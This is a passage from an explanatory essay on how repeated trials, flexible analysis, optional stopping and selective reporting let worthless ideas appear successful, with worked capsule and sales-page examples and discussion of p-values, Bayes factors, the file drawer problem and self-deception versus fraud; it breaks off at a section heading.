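# Testing a Failing Idea Until It Succeeds: Chance Results, Confirmation Bias and Self-Deception in Researchers and Founders

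## How a failing idea comes to look successful

When a trial of an idea fails, researchers and founders often change the conditions and try again, and many stop changing things once a trial succeeds. This is an ordinary part of invention, and many useful things began as failures. But the same procedure can produce a success even when the idea is worthless, and the person who ran the trials can sincerely believe the result. Statisticians can explain how such successes arise, while psychologists and philosophers study the belief in them.

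In an invented example, a researcher thinks that a herbal capsule improves memory, but it has no effect on anyone. She recruits 100 volunteers, gives half of them the capsule and half a dummy pill, and counts how many words each can recall from a list. The two groups do about equally well. She suspects that the dose was too low, so she doubles it and recruits another 100 people. When that fails too, she tries students, then pensioners, then the capsule at breakfast, then at bedtime. In all, she tests 20 variants of the idea, each under different conditions. In the seventeenth (double dose, people over sixty, taken in the evening), the capsule group recalls an average of 1.9 more words than the other group, with p = 0.03, which is low enough for most journals. The last three variants fail. She concludes that the capsule works only under the conditions of the seventeenth variant, and writes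 up that result.

A founder can do much the same without any statistics. He sells an online course, and about 20 of every 1,000 visitors to his sales page buy it. He rewrites the headline, swaps the photograph, changes the price, and sends 1,000 visitors to each new version. None of his changes affects what visitors do. The first nineteen versions sell about as many courses as the old page. The twentieth sells 29, and he stops there, convinced that he has found the page that works. At the true rate of 20 in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 visitors will produce 29 or more sales about three times in a hundred, so his result is about as surprising as hers. He will budget for 29 sales per 1,000 visitors next month and will most likely get about 20.

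Three things go wrong in these cases. The first is that running more trials makes a lucky result more likely. A worthless capsule will sometimes look effective because the people who got it happened to have better memories, and with 20 trials there are 20 chances for that to happen.

Choices made after seeing the data give a failing idea more chances to look successful. Suppose the researcher measured recall both immediately and an hour later, and in each trial kept whichever result looked better. Each trial would then have two chances to succeed, but she would count only one. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly raises the rate of false findings.

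Both of these do harm mainly because the researcher believes her one success in twenty and has an excuse for every failure: the dose was wrong, the students were tired, or the morning is a bad time for memory. By the time she writes her paper, she calls the failures "pilot work" and may no longer think of them as tests of the capsule. Correcting the arithmetic won't solve this, because she must first accept that there were 20 trials.

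### The statistics of the seventeenth trial

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the idea has no effect: here, that the capsule leaves recall unchanged. Even if that is true, two groups of 50 people will rarely have the same average. Say that individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 words, which is roughly how far a typical person falls from the average. The difference between two group averages then has a standard deviation of

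5 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1 word.

Gaps of half a word or a word are therefore common. A gap of 1.9 words or more in the capsule's favour occurs about 3 per cent of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Only gains enter the calculation because she counts only gains as successes. A fair coin has about the same chance, 1 in 32, of landing heads five times in a row.

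By convention, many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. In the capsule trials, significance requires a gain of about 1.7 words. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the cut-off is part of a study's design and should stay fixed regardless of the data, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data.

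A false positive is a test result that shows an effect where there is none. If the null hypothesis is true and the cut-off is 0.05, one test in twenty will give a false positive on average, so she could expect one from her twenty tests. The size of her gain is unremarkable too, because the best of 20 worthless variants of this design will show an average gain of about 1.9 words, the same as hers.

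A researcher is right to say that a single failed trial does not show that an idea is worthless. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect, and it depends on the size of the effect. A trial of this size would succeed about 80 per cent of the time if the capsule really added 2.5 words, but only about 26 per cent of the time if it added one. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each reach p = 0.10. None is significant on its own, but together they give a p-value of 0.01.

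How far the seventeenth trial should move anyone's opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that the capsule adds 2.5 words. If she had planned and run just one trial, learning only that it succeeded would give a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16. But the exact result is more informative. The gain of 1.9 words is a narrow success, and a gain of almost exactly that size is only about 5 times as probable under the claim as under the null hypothesis. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which gives the American Statistical Association's position, makes the general point that a p-value near 0.05, taken alone, is weak evidence against the null hypothesis.

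The likelihood ratio says how far to move, and one also needs a place to start. The prior is the probability given to a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability given to it afterwards. Written as odds, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Someone who gave the capsule one chance in ten of working starts at odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36 per cent. Someone who gave it one chance in a hundred, given how many herbal remedies have been said to improve memory, ends up at about 5 per cent. Even if the seventeenth trial were the only one ever run, both should still think the capsule probably doesn't work.

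The successful trial was one of 20. A colleague who knows that she would have announced any success among them learns almost nothing from the announcement. A worthless capsule would have produced at least one success with a probability of about 64 per cent, and a capsule that worked in every variant would almost certainly have done so, which makes the likelihood ratio about 1.6. The full record, including failed and unreported trials, is evidence against the capsule. A capsule that added 2.5 words in every variant would have succeeded in about 16 of the 20 trials, whereas hers succeeded in one. She can still claim that it works only at a double dose, in the evening, for people over sixty. But before the trials she had no reason to prefer that claim to nineteen others like it, so its prior is much lower than the prior for the capsule as a whole.

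### What a p-value is not

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that chance alone is at work, so it cannot be the probability that this assumption is true. It is therefore a mistake to read p = 0.03 as a 3 per cent chance that the result is a fluke and a 97 per cent chance that the capsule works. In the invented case, the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is still 0.03.

A 5 per cent cut-off means that, over many tests in which there is nothing to find, about 5 per cent will give a significant result anyway. It is not the risk that a particular significant finding is mistaken. As Greenland and colleagues point out, if the null hypothesis is true and a researcher rejects it, the chance that she is in error is 100 per cent.

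A small p-value does not guarantee that the result will be repeated, either. If the capsule does nothing, the chance that an identical new trial gives p = 0.03 or less is 3 per cent, just as it was the first time. The p-value also does not measure the size or importance of an effect, because a trivial difference can have a tiny p-value if the sample is big enough. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found these misreadings among students, researchers and professional statisticians.

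A p-value tests the null hypothesis together with every other assumption behind the calculation, including the assumption that nobody picked that p-value for being small. People usually think it tests the null hypothesis alone, and this less familiar misunderstanding does the most to make the capsule look effective. The researcher picked her 0.03 because it was small. The figure is correct for one trial considered alone, but it does not describe how often her way of working would produce such a result from a useless capsule. Wasserstein and Lazar call p-values selected in this way "essentially uninterpretable". They ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every analysis they ran, because without that information a reader cannot tell the seventeenth of twenty trials from a first and only one.

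### Bias, self-deception and fraud

Researchers who leave 19 failures out of a paper usually don't intend to cheat, though it may look that way. Simmons and colleagues attribute flexible analysis to uncertainty about the best way to make each decision and the wish to find a significant result, rather than to malice.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes it as "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence" and contrasts it with the work of an attorney, who builds a one-sided case deliberately. People test ideas one-sidedly even when they have no reason to care whether the ideas are true. One common form of the mistake is to use only half of the likelihood ratio. The researcher sees that a working capsule would produce a good result like the seventeenth,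 but does not ask how often a useless capsule would produce one.

Self-deception is a narrower thing. It means coming to hold a false belief, through one's own motivated handling of evidence, that the evidence available does not support. Philosophers disagree about almost everything else to do with it, including whether people deceive themselves on purpose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) makes clear. The philosopher Alfred Mele has proposed conditions that avoid any secret plan to fool oneself. In their core version the belief is false, the person treats the relevant data in a way that her motives bias, this treatment causes the belief, and the data in her possession favour the opposite conclusion. (Mele later added, among other things, that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance that she is wrong.)

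The capsule researcher fits the core version well. She has spent two years on the capsule and wants it to work, she has excused the failures and kept the success, and her notebooks contain 19 trials that point the other way. A colleague who reads only the published account of the seventeenth trial and believes it holds the same false belief, but he is not deceiving himself. His error is innocent because he has never seen the evidence in her notebooks that would have corrected it.

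The same difference applies in business. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a woman whose business shows signs of failing, but who insists that things are picking up and even takes out a loan. At some level she is aware of the facts that should change her mind. The founder with the sales page would be in her position if he borrowed money because of the twentieth version's results while the results of the other nineteen were in the same spreadsheet. Confirmation bias alone might make him overrate the twentieth version, but self-deception also requires a motive at work, a false belief, and contrary evidence within his reach.

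In fraud, the investigator knows that the claim is unsupported and presents it as supported anyway. An honest enthusiast may leave out exactly the same results, so the omission alone does not distinguish the two. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025) oversees the federal rule on misconduct in research supported by the Public Health Service, under which a finding of misconduct depends partly on state of mind. The rule's definition of falsification includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research, which could describe the 19 missing trials. But a finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice, and the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The rule excludes honest error. Acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of, for instance, falsification, which covers some of the cases between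 self-deception and outright lying.

Deliberate and unwitting selection are hard to tell apart in practice, as Nickerson concedes. Unwitting selection can also become deliberate. Suppose a colleague counts the trials in a researcher's notebooks and explains to her why a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence after 20 attempts. If she understands him and still presents the seventeenth trial as the only one she ran, she can no longer claim it was an honest mistake.

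## How many trials it takes to succeed by chance

The colleague who counts the trials in her notebooks can also calculate how likely a useless capsule was to give her a success. With a cut-off of 0.05, a trial of a worthless idea fails with probability 0.95. Two such trials both fail with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.0975, or just under 10 per cent. Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, checks this figure by adding the probabilities that only the first trial succeeds (0.0475), only the second succeeds (0.0475) and both succeed (0.0025).

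With more trials it is easier to find the chance that everything fails and subtract it from 1. If α (alpha) is the cut-off and k is the number of trials, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − α)^k.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which means that knowing the result of one does not help anybody predict another. At a cut-off of 0.05 it gives these figures:

| Trials of a worthless idea | Chance of at least one success |
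|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Twenty trials of a capsule that does nothing will produce no successes about 36 per cent of the time, exactly one about 38 per cent of the time, and two or more the remaining 26 per cent. The researcher's record of one success and 19 failures is therefore the most likely result for a capsule that does nothing.

If each trial has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, someone who keeps going until one succeeds will need 20 trials on average. Let w be that average. The first trial always counts as one, and 95 times in 100 it fails and the wait starts again, so w = 1 + 0.95w, which gives w = 20. About half of these people will succeed by the fourteenth trial, but a few very long waits pull the average up. Earlier failures don't affect the next trial, so after 19 failures the chance of a lucky success on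 the twentieth is still 5 per cent.

The founder's standard of 29 sales was slightly stricter. If none of his twenty versions of the page had any effect on sales, the chance that at least one would still meet that standard was a little under 50%.

In 2015 the journalist John Bohannon used the same arithmetic to plan a hoax. *I Fooled Millions Into Thinking Chocolate Helps Weight Loss* describes how he and two television reporters ran a real trial in which some dieters ate a daily bar of dark chocolate. They took 18 different measurements from 15 people, which by the formula gave them a 60 per cent chance of at least one significant result. They didn't know whether the headline would be about sleep, blood pressure or weight. It turned out to be weight, and news outlets in more than 20 countries carried the story.

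### Trials that share their luck

Bohannon's measurements weren't independent, as he acknowledged. He said this might have raised the true chance above 60 per cent, but it more likely lowered it. People who happen to lose weight will often have better cholesterol readings too, so 18 related measurements offer fewer than 18 separate chances of success. If all 18 were copies of a single measurement, the chance would be 5 per cent.

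Suppose the capsule researcher had saved money by recruiting one group of 50 people for the dummy pill and comparing all 20 capsule groups with it. Any two comparisons would then have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance of at least one false positive would drop from 64 per cent to about 34 per cent. She would still average one false positive per 20 comparisons, so when any occurred, there would be about three on average. If the dummy-pill group happened to have poor memories, many of the capsule groups would look good by comparison. Lee, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials*, describe this pattern in medical trials that test several treatments against a shared control group. Three successes against a shared group are much weaker evidence than three from separate trials.

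The correction needed for the number of trials therefore depends on how closely the trials are related. *Comparison of Bayesian and Frequentist Multiplicity Correction For Testing Mutually Exclusive Hypotheses* (Chang and Berger, 2016) shows that for equally correlated tests, the necessary correction shrinks from the full amount at a correlation of 0 to nothing at a correlation of 1. If a lucky result in one trial makes a lucky result in another less likely, the chance of at least one success can exceed the formula's figure, though never k × α. Repeated looks at one growing sample are positively correlated, because each look includes the people from the last.

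### What one success in twenty variants shows

The formula assumes the capsule has no effect, but the researcher can still claim that hers works only in the seventeenth variant. That could be true even if the other 19 variants failed, so it needs a separate calculation.

Assume that before the first trial there was a 10 per cent chance that the capsule worked in exactly one of the 20 variants, and a 90 per cent chance that it worked in none. She had no reason to favour any variant, so each gets a twentieth of the 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. A trial succeeds with probability 0.80 in the variant where the capsule works and 0.05 in any other. The calculation counts each trial only as a success or a failure, which works in her favour because the seventeenth only just succeeded.

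Her record is a success in the seventeenth variant and failures in the other 19. Its probability depends on where, if anywhere, the capsule works:

- If it works nowhere, the seventeenth trial succeeded by luck and the rest failed as they should: 0.05 × 0.95^19.
- If it works in the seventeenth variant, the probability is 0.80 × 0.95^19. This is 16 times as large.
- If it works in some other variant, say the fourth, then the fourth trial missed a real effect, the seventeenth succeeded by luck, and the other 18 failed: 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.95^18. Divided by the first figure, this is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

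The claim that the capsule works *somewhere* covers 20 equally likely possibilities, one with a likelihood ratio of 16 and nineteen with a ratio of 0.20/0.95. Its own likelihood ratio is their average:

(16 + 19 × 0.20/0.95) / 20 = (16 + 4) / 20 = 1.

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should not change anyone's mind. After 20 trials and 2,000 volunteers, the chance that the capsule works somewhere is still 10 per cent. All the trials have done is to move most of that 10 per cent onto the seventeenth variant:

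| Where the capsule works | Prior | Likelihood ratio (against "nowhere") | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the seventeenth variant | 0.5% | 16 | 8% |
| In one of the other nineteen | 9.5% | 0.21 | 2% |
| Nowhere | 90% | 1 | 90% |

Each posterior here is the prior times the likelihood ratio. The results already add up to 100 per cent, so they don't need the usual rescaling.

The ratio is exactly 1, whatever the power of the trials, because 20 variants tested at a cut-off of 0.05 produce one false positive on average, and she got one success. One success in only five variants would have been mild evidence for the capsule, with a ratio of about 3.4, and would have raised the probability from 10 to 27 per cent. One success in 40 would have been evidence against it and lowered the probability to about 6 per cent.

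The 8 per cent depends heavily on the equal split. If she had had a good reason, before any trial, to put half of her 10 per cent on a double dose in the evening for people over sixty, the same record would have left that variant with a probability of about 47 per cent. The reason has to come before the trials because almost anyone can think of one afterwards, such as that older people have more memory to regain and that sleep helps to fix what they have learned. She would also have found an explanation if the students had done well at breakfast.

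The seventeenth group's scores are the same however many groups she tested, so against the claim that the capsule works nowhere, the likelihood ratio for the seventeenth variant is 16 whether she ran one trial or 20. Some people conclude that the number of other trials cannot matter, but it changes the prior. Chang and Berger study the same set-up, in which at most one of several hypotheses is true, and correct for the number of hypotheses by dividing the prior equally among them. Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, likewise apply the penalty for testing many things through the prior probabilities.

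Her best next step is an exact replication, which means repeating the successful trial with nothing changed, on new people. It would cost her 100 volunteers, the same as a twenty-first variant. At present the odds that the capsule works in the seventeenth variant are 8 to 92. A successful replication multiplies them by 0.80/0.05 = 16:

8/92 × 16 = 128/92, or a probability of about 58 per cent.

A failed one multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21:

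8/92 × 0.21 = 1.7/92, or a probability of about 2 per cent.

She should expect the replication to fail, since its chance of success is only 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × 0.05 = 0.11. If it succeeds, the odds that her idea is right are still only somewhat better than even. A second successful replication would raise the probability to about 96 per cent.

Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006), in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, tested a deliberately silly idea, that people's star signs are linked to their illnesses. They randomly split Ontario's 10.7 million adults into two halves. In the first half, they searched common hospital diagnoses until they found two for each star sign that were significantly more frequent among people born under it. Virgos, for example, had more severe vomiting in pregnancy, and Scorpios had more lymphoid leukaemia. They then tested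 all 24 findings on the second half, and only two held up, gastrointestinal bleeding in Leos and upper arm fractures in Sagittarians.

Those two surviving results are no reason to believe in astrology. Austin and colleagues point out that 24 tests of worthless claims have a 70.8 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and by the same arithmetic they will produce two or more about a third of the time. Replications also count as trials, because a researcher who tries to replicate 24 lucky findings and reports only the two that hold up is again selecting chance results.

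### The file drawer

An onlooker reads the capsule researcher's paper, which describes a single trial with a double dose in the evening for people over sixty. Like her, he gives the capsule a 10 per cent chance of working, but he has heard of only one version, so he assigns the whole 10 per cent to that one. Because the trial succeeded, he applies the likelihood ratio of 16, which raises his odds from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, a probability of 64 per cent. His arithmetic is correct, but he doesn't know about the other 19 trials. The researcher does, and she should put the probability at 8 per cent.

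Psychologists call this the file drawer problem. Robert Rosenthal described its extreme form in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979), in which journals contain the 5 per cent of studies that are false positives, while the other 95 per cent sit in file drawers. To estimate how much the problem threatens a published conclusion, he proposed calculating how many unreported failures it would take to overturn it. A conclusion that a few unreported failures could overturn deserves much less trust than one that could withstand hundreds.

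If 20 laboratories each test one variant of the capsule, on average one will succeed by chance, and it may publish in good faith while the other 19 move on to something else. The journal's readers and the successful laboratory then see the success but not the failures. A researcher who ran all 20 trials herself is better placed to judge the result because she knows about the failures.

Many null results (results that don't support the hypothesis under test) still go unpublished. At the end of 2024 the publisher Springer Nature surveyed more than 11,000 researchers, and 85 per cent agreed that sharing such results is important. The survey summary, *What 11,000 researchers said about null results*, reports that 68 per cent of those who had obtained null results had shared them in some form, but only 30 per cent had submitted them to a journal. The chapter *Challenges in publishing null results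 in a journal* reports that journals accepted 58 per cent of the submitted manuscripts and rejected 37 per cent. Most unpublished null results therefore seem never to reach an editor, partly because researchers expect rejection.

### Why a lucky success also looks large

Flukes in small samples look large, so readers can't recognise them by their size. A capsule trial with 50 people in each group can succeed only if it shows a gain of at least about 1.7 words, whatever the capsule's true effect. If the capsule does nothing, the researcher's lucky successes will show an average gain of about 2.1 words.

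Now suppose the capsule works a little and adds half a word. A trial of this size will detect the effect only about one time in eight, and the average gain in successful trials will again be about 2.1 words, more than four times the real effect. A reader who sees only the successes could hardly tell the slightly useful capsule from the useless one, because the reported gain depends mostly on the sample size. With 800 people in each group, the gain needed for significance falls to about 0.4 words. The trial would then detect the half-word effect nearly two times in three, and the average gain in successful trials would be about 0.65 words.

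The founder faces the same problem. If he sent only 100 visitors to each version of his page, he would expect two sales from each, but about one batch in twenty would bring five or more by chance. That version would appear to sell two and a half times as well as the old one. With 1,000 visitors per version, he would expect 20 sales, and about one batch in twenty would bring 28 or more, an apparent improvement of only 40 per cent.

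Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure it as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is a harmless 1.12 when power is 80 per cent, but exaggeration becomes a serious problem when power is below about 50 per cent. One of their examples is a study that reported a difference of 17 percentage points in women's voting preferences between phases of the menstrual cycle. Polls show that very few people change their minds during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as a generous guess at the real difference. With a real difference of that size, the study would have had a power of 6 per cent. Its significant results would have exaggerated the difference nearly tenfold on average, and about a quarter of them would have pointed in the wrong direction.

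Researchers often reason that if an effect reached significance despite a small sample and crude measurements, it must be strong. Gelman and Carlin call this a common misconception. The reasoning fails for the capsule, whose gain looks so big because the sample is small.

Low power is common in medicine too. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analysed 23,747 results of randomised trials from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. They estimated the median power at 13 per cent, about what the capsule trials would have for an effect of half a word. A result that only just reached significance could be expected to overstate the true effect by a factor of 1.7. A stricter cut-off lets fewer false positives through, but it also lowers power and can make the exaggeration worse, as van Zwet and Cator (2020)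 warn in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. At a cut-off of 0.005, a capsule trial would have to show a gain of at least 2.6 words to succeed.

Statisticians disagree about how to teach this. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, criticises Gelman and Carlin's approach and prefers teaching researchers to calculate the smallest effect that could reach significance in their study, which for the capsule is the 1.7 words. Gelman replied that he still recommends his and Carlin's calculations before nearly any study. Both accept that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates. Lakens's figure is easier to calculate because it doesn't require a guess about the true effect, but researchers need such a guess to estimate the size of the exaggeration.

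Large replication projects find smaller effects than the original studies did, as the winner's curse predicts. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated studies behind 274 positive claims. The median correlation, a measure of the strength of an effect on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. They expected some decline because they had chosen only positive results to repeat. It is harder to say how much of the decline comes from that choice and how much from other differences between the studies.

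Exaggerated results can also lead researchers to make the replication meant to check them too small. If the capsule researcher believes her gain of 1.9 words, she will calculate that she needs 86 people in each group for 80 per cent power. If the real gain is half a word, a trial of that size will succeed only about 16 per cent of the time, and she would need more than 1,200 people in each group for 80 per cent power.

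## Stopping when the result looks good

Recruiting 1,200 people for each group is expensive, so a researcher with a disappointing trial may prefer to add a few people at a time and see whether the result improves. Suppose the capsule researcher had never changed the dose or the time of day and had just kept recruiting. Her first 50 people in each group show a gain of 1.1 words, with p = 0.27. (The p-values here count losses as well as gains, as the standard tables do.) She adds another 50 to each group, and the gain over all 200 people is 1.2 words, with p = 0.09. That looks promising, so she adds 50 more to each. The gain is still 1.2 words, but the larger sample brings the p-value down to 0.04. She stops and reports a trial of 300 people.

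This is optional stopping, which means checking results as they arrive and using them to decide when to stop. The mistake is easy to miss because she left nobody out and kept the conditions the same. But she would have stopped if the p-value had been below 0.05 after 100 people or after 200, so a useless capsule had three chances to produce a significant result. She also adds people only when the result isn't significant, so she never learns whether a significant result would have faded with another 50 people.

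In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the chance of a false positive for a researcher who tests after every equal-sized batch of data and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, reproduce their figures, which appear below beside those for separate trials.

| Looks or trials | False positives, one growing sample | False positives, separate trials |
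|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Checking a test again as more data comes in does less harm than starting a new test, because each check includes the earlier data. If the first 100 people showed no gain, they still hold the average down when the next 100 are added.

This drag weakens as the sample grows, which is why unlimited looking makes success certain. Among 10,000 people, the first 100 hardly affect the average, so a look at 10,000 is almost a fresh chance. A look at a million is almost another, and there is no end to such chances. The law of the iterated logarithm makes this exact. Divide the gain by its standard deviation to get a score called z, which has to pass 1.96 in either direction for a p-value below 0.05. If the capsule does nothing, the highest peaks of z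 after n observations grow roughly like

√(2 ln ln n),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This has no upper limit, so z will eventually pass 1.96 or any other fixed cut-off. But it grows extremely slowly. It passes 1.96 at about 900 observations and 3 at about 10^39.

Reinagel (2023), in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, simulated 10,000 studies of an effect that did not exist. Each began with eight animals per group and added four at a time until the result was significant or the sample reached 1,000. About 43 per cent ended with a false positive. A researcher will usually run out of money before a false positive becomes certain, but by then she can have made one several times more likely.

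### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Statisticians accept these figures but have argued since the 1950s about what follows from them. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) gives an example with fruit flies. A biologist catches 12 flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and wants to test whether the two colours are equally common. Counting only an excess of white eyes, the p-value is 0.07 if she had planned to catch 12 flies and 0.03 if she had planned to continue until she caught three with red eyes, so the same data are significant only under the second plan.

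The p-value depends on the plan because it includes results that might have happened but didn't, and the second plan could have gone on to 20 flies or 50. A likelihood ratio uses only the flies she caught. Take the claim that three-quarters of the flies have white eyes. Compared with the assumption of equal numbers, its likelihood ratio is

(0.75^9 × 0.25^3) / 0.5^12 = 4.8.

The result could have occurred in 220 different orders under the first plan and 55 under the second, but that number cancels out because it multiplies both the top and bottom of the ratio.

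The statistician Leonard Savage concluded that the stopping rule has no bearing on what the data show. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) records his defense of this view at a meeting in 1959. When he first heard it from George Barnard in 1952, he thought it scandalous that a professional could believe something so wrong. By 1959 Savage could scarcely believe that anyone resisted the idea, while Barnard had partly changed his mind. Barnard now held that the stopping rule is irrelevant when choosing between fully specified hypotheses, but matters when testing a single hypothesis with no definite alternative. He said that if somebody sets out to prove extrasensory perception and vows to continue until he gets a one-in-ten-thousand result, one should look at how long it took him. Peter Armitage objected that Savage's method ignores whether a researcher deliberately stopped once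 the data were far enough from the hypothesis, and warned that anyone who didn't know about this would be misled.

Savage's allies like to make fun of the p-value's dependence on the experimenter's plans. The philosopher Deborah Mayo retells one of their jokes in *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013). An analyst phones a researcher to congratulate him on a significant result, then calls back to withdraw it because the experimenter had meant to stop at significance. He calls a third time to reinstate it, because the experimenter had in fact planned on 169 observations all along. The joke assumes that a stopping rule is a private intention and so cannot change the evidence. Mayo replies that the intention leads to a different experiment. If the experimenter will continue until the result is significant, even a useless capsule is sure to pass the test, so passing is no evidence that the capsule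 works. In her view, Bayesians are the ones allowed to cheat, because they may ignore the stopping rule.

Steele (2013), in *Persistent experimenters, stopping rules, and statistical inference*, defends Bayesians by distinguishing between choosing an experiment and interpreting its results. Bayesians agree that someone deciding which trial to fund should consider every possible outcome, but once the results are in, they consider only what happened. Steele argues that this distinction undermines the case against them, and offers three explanations of why the opposite view might seem right even to people with Bayesian sympathies.

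Fletcher takes the other side without relying on p-values, which a Bayesian could dismiss. He defines an experiment's unreliability as the probability that it will support a claim more strongly than a chosen threshold when a rival claim is true. This definition works with any measure of evidence. Savage's principle then implies that two experiments can provide equally good evidence even though one was far more likely to mislead. Fletcher writes that people can accept this only if they deny that this kind of reliability has even a minimal bearing on how strongly the results support a claim.

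The two sides disagree less about the capsule than they seem to. The researcher's 300 people gave a gain of 1.2 words and p = 0.04. Mayo would discount the p-value because of the extra looks. Savage could ignore the looks and still be unimpressed, because a gain of 1.2 words in that trial is about 1.5 times as probable if the capsule does nothing as it is if the capsule adds 2.5 words. A result that only just reaches significance becomes worse evidence for a given effect as the sample grows. With 50 people in each group, such a result favours the 2.5-word claim over no effect by about 6 to 1. With 200 in each group, it favours no effect by about 15 to 1. Adding people until the result is significant therefore weakens her case in Savage's calculation too, because it makes the sample larger.

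### A limit on misleading evidence

She could instead claim that the capsule adds 1.2 words, which has a likelihood ratio of nearly 9, but she took that figure from the data. To prevent this, Bayesians average the likelihood ratio over all the effect sizes that seemed possible beforehand, giving more weight to the more probable ones. This average is called a Bayes factor. Kerridge, in *Bounds for the frequency of misleading Bayes inferences* (1963), proved that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that a Bayes factor against it will ever reach k is at most 1/k, however often the researcher looks at the data.

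To prove this, we can list every sequence of results that would bring the Bayes factor to k for the first time. Each is at least k times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. Their probabilities add up to at most 1 under the alternative, so they add up to at most 1/k under the null hypothesis.

Savage made the same point with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. A man who wants to convince others that it is mostly red draws one ball at a time, putting each back. Every red ball multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and every black one divides it by 3. He will stop when the ratio passes 10, which happens when he has drawn three more reds than blacks and the ratio is 27. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that he ever gets there is 1 in 27, even with no limit on the number of draws.

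Suppose someone gives the capsule a 50 per cent chance of working and will announce success when that rises to 95 per cent. Her odds start at 1 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so she needs a Bayes factor of 19. If the capsule does nothing, the probability that she ever announces success is at most 1 in 19, or about 5.3 per cent, compared with 100 per cent under a p-value cut-off with unlimited looks. If she had started at 10 per cent, she would need a Bayes factor of 171, and the probability would be at most 1 in 171.

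De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, distinguishes three things people mean when they say Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping: that the calculation is the same whatever the stopping rule, that posteriors stay accurate (so that claims given 95 per cent are true 95 per cent of the time), or that false positives remain rare. The accuracy of the posteriors depends on the priors. If one capsule in a hundred works but a researcher gives each a prior of 50 per cent, far fewer than 95 per cent of the successes she announces will be real.

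Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examined a more basic failure in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996). Ordinarily, a prior equals the average of the posteriors that an experiment might produce, each weighted by its probability. An experiment therefore cannot be certain to raise the probability of a claim, because the average would then be higher than the prior. This reasoning requires countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of separate possibilities add up to the probability of the whole list. Some convenient priors break that rule, including the flat prior, which treats all effect sizes from minus infinity to infinity as equally likely. Any particular range, such as 0 to 1 word, must then have a probability of zero, yet all the ranges together must have a probability of 1.

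With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the capsule improves memory is 1 minus the p-value for a gain. A researcher who keeps collecting data can therefore push it above 95 per cent even if the capsule does nothing. Savage replied to a similar example that anyone with a very broad prior already believes the effect is very unlikely to be close to zero. That is a good reason not to use such a prior for a herbal capsule.

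The 1/k limit also requires one of the hypotheses being compared to be exactly true, as Sanborn and Hills point out. They compare the claim that a coin lands heads three times in four with the claim that it lands heads one time in four. If the coin is fair, both claims are false. The number of heads minus the number of tails will eventually reach any value, positive or negative, so a researcher who keeps flipping can get evidence as strong as she wants for either claim.

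The limit applies to one unbroken series of results, so a researcher can get round it by dropping losing runs. Suppose the man with the urn stops whenever black gets three ahead, throws away that run and starts again. If the urn is mostly black, each run has a 1 in 28 chance of ending with red three ahead. He has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 28 runs, and if he keeps starting again he is certain to succeed eventually. The run he reports has a likelihood ratio of 27 in his favour, but each run he threw away had a ratio of 27 against him. Two failures and one success together favour the truth by 27 to 1. Savage's principle doesn't justify leaving out the failures, because it applies to all the data collected. Critics of Daryl Bem's precognition experiments suspect something similar because the sample sizes are uneven.

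### How often people stop early

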